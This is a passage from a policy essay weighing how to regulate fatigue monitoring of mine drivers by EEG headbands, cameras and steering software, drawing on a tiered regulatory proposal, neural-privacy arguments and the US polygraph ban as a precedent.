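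The headband would fall in tier 3, and so would the camera and steering software if drivers couldn't refuse them. None would face a presumptive ban just for measuring fatigue. That would change if the mine used the data to infer depression and then dismissed a driver, because the proposal bans hidden or coercive inference about a "core attribute", such as mental health, when it is used in a major decision. Anyone seeking an exception must show legal authority, necessity and that no less restrictive option exists.

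Horiuchi distinguishes the harm of a wrong score, which can get an alert driver fired, from the harm of an accurate one, which can reveal something she had good reason to keep private. More accurate software reduces the first harm but can increase the second, so the employer has separate duties for each.

Horiuchi acknowledges that the strongest alternative is to regulate only harmful uses. A ban on suspending drivers over fatigue scores, for example, is much shorter than seven questions and three tiers. Horiuchi replies that a use rule acts too late. By the time a second employer rejects a driver because of an old score, the first may have passed it on without any record of how the software produced it.

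That reply supports limits on storing and sharing scores, but it doesn't show that the whole system is necessary. The company responsible for the monitoring would answer most of the questions itself, and the mine has an incentive to say that refusing causes no serious disadvantage. Horiuchi concedes that companies may classify their systems strategically and that nobody has tested the thresholds.

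### Why brain recordings may need extra protection

In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025) defend special treatment for neural data. They argue that brain signals include involuntary and subconscious activity, so people can reveal things they don't know about themselves. They add that users often have no practical way to inspect, correct or delete what a device has captured.

The argument about control doesn't distinguish between the three sensors very well, since a driver can't easily control her eyelids or disguise hundreds of small steering corrections. The steering software may even be harder to avoid, because it is part of the truck and she may not know it is running.

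The argument about inspection is stronger. If the camera gives her a 4, she can watch the video and point out that she was squinting into the sun, but she can't explain what went wrong with an EEG score by looking at a page of voltages. An EEG recording can also contain signs of epilepsy, which her steering is unlikely to reveal. These are good reasons for strict limits on keeping and reusing brain recordings, but not for treating a suspension over an EEG score as worse than one over a camera score.

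*Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* describes a proposal by some advocates to go further and treat neural data like organs for transplant, which people could donate but not sell. That would stop a headband company from buying drivers' recordings, but the mine could still collect them with opt-in consent, which is a weak safeguard at work.

*Brain Data in Context* (2024) argues that stressing what is distinctive about brain privacy may weaken efforts to pass stronger privacy law in general. It also seems possible that special protection for brain data would help those efforts, since Colorado's neural data bill passed almost unanimously and legislators may find it easier to agree on brain data than on privacy as a whole. But if they protect only brain data, the driver monitored by a camera gains no protection.

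### The polygraph precedent

The United States has already limited employers' use of the polygraph, a doubtful test of the mind. A polygraph records changes in breathing, blood pressure or pulse, and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner then judges whether the person is lying. Before Congress limited them, employers gave about two million polygraph tests a year, according to *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*.

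The evidence for polygraph tests was poor, especially for screening job applicants and staff. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress, reviewed ten field studies of criminal investigations. On average, examiners correctly identified 86% of guilty people but wrongly judged 19% of innocent people deceptive. The agency found almost no research on screening. It calculated that if 50 of 1,000 people were guilty and the test was 95% accurate, half of those who failed would be innocent. Similarly, when dangerous episodes are rare, many fatigue alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate.

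The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from using lie detectors. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), an employer may not require, request or suggest a test, ask about the results of an earlier one, or punish anyone for refusing one. Workers can sue for reinstatement and lost pay. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, they can't sign these rights away in an employment contract.

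The ban on asking is particularly relevant to brain monitoring because workers don't have to prove they were pressured, and nobody can draw conclusions from who volunteered. A similar rule for brain data would stop the office from offering its earbuds.

The act has several exemptions. It doesn't apply to government employers, and the federal government may test some contractors in defence and intelligence work. Private employers may use polygraphs, but no other lie detectors, in three situations:

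- investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, when they reasonably suspect an employee who had access to the property
- hiring for certain security jobs
- hiring for jobs with direct access to controlled drugs, or investigating current staff who had access

Even then, the worker can refuse or stop the test. In a theft investigation, the employer must explain its suspicion in writing beforehand and needs additional evidence to punish the worker over the result or a refusal. Legislators could adapt the evidence requirement to fatigue. A supervisor who saw a level 4 could offer the driver a break but would need separate evidence, such as a failed reaction test, to suspend them.

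The act seems to have pushed some employers towards another doubtful test. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) says the ban boosted written honesty tests, with questions such as "how often do you blush?" and "do you make your bed?" Researchers disagreed about whether these tests worked. FindLaw reported an estimate that employers were using up to five million a year by 1990. Written tests existed before the ban, so it didn't create all of that demand. But it covered only mechanical and electrical devices, so employers could still look for the same trait with a questionnaire. It is unclear what happened to theft, which the agency considered very hard to measure.

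Government screening continued because of the exemption. A 2003 National Research Council study found that polygraphs could detect lies about specific incidents better than chance, but far from perfectly. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, the study team's article in Issues in Science and Technology, concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough to rely on for security screening. In October 2006, the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen staff unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007).

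Polygraph testing is an imperfect comparison for fatigue monitoring because a tired driver usually benefits from an accurate warning, while a liar wants to beat the test. A false fatigue alarm may waste only a few minutes, but someone could lose a job over a false polygraph result. Researchers can also check a fatigue score against missed responses, whereas they often can't establish who lied. If a monitor fails to detect that a driver is asleep, people can die within seconds.

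Brain monitoring is more intrusive than a polygraph test in one respect, because a headband records for the whole shift. The polygraph precedent supports a ban on using fatigue scores in hiring and discipline much better than it supports a ban on alarms in the cab. It fits the office's attention scores more closely, since the employer uses them to judge workers and they don't prevent accidents.

The act might already cover EEG used to detect lying, because its definition of a lie detector includes any device "similar" to a polygraph that someone uses to judge honesty. If an employer recorded staff's EEG while showing them journalists' names, to find out who was lying about a leak, a court could well treat the equipment as a lie detector.

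### A ban or strict conditions?

How much a ban on headbands would reduce safety depends on what the headbands add to other measures. If, to use invented numbers, cameras alone caught 80 of every 100 dangerous episodes and cameras and headbands together caught 88, a ban would mean missing eight more. On present evidence, the real number could be close to zero or much higher. A complete ban would also prevent the workplace trials that could measure it, unless legislators exempted research.

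A ban gives the most freedom to workers who can't safely say no. A driver who wants her employer to provide a warning device loses that option, although she might still buy one herself. Any ban would need an exception for assistive technology.

Conditional permission would keep the alarm but limit what the employer can see. The most important condition is that only the wearer receives the alert. SmartCap's system already warns the driver first, so a wearer-only version would leave out the later alarm to the employer. Drivers might accept this version more readily, because supervisors wouldn't see the scores and couldn't punish drivers for them.

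If only the driver gets the alarm, she may ignore it because she needs the money, or she may already be asleep. No workplace study appears to have compared alerting only the wearer with alerting a supervisor. As a compromise, the device could alert a dispatcher only when the driver doesn't respond, without sending the score or keeping a history. The driver would also need a right to a paid break so that she could afford to stop.

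Even if only the wearer received the alerts, the mine could still dismiss a driver for not wearing the headband. Under Horiuchi's proposal, a compulsory headband would therefore stay in tier 3 even if the employer received no data. An optional one would probably fall into tier 2 because it monitors continuously.

A ban on storing the data would do most to prevent repurposing. Magee and colleagues recommend processing raw data on the device or on nearby equipment that the user controls. But without stored data, nobody could check a disputed score or investigate why an alarm failed before a crash. The mine would also lose data that might reveal a dangerous roster. Letting the driver keep her own encrypted copy would partly solve these problems, though an employer could pressure her to hand it over unless the law banned that too.

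Requiring union agreement would give drivers power to negotiate over breaks, data access and discipline before employers introduced the headbands. It could also delay or block a useful safety device. Workers without a union would need an elected committee or a ballot. Giving each driver the right to choose a reaction test instead would protect those who were outvoted, but these tests can miss fatigue that develops between one test and the next.

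Conditions are also harder to enforce than a ban. A driver knows whether she is wearing a headband, but she can't see whether it is sending her scores to the office. The law would have to give inspectors the power and the budget to examine the software and check it again after updates.
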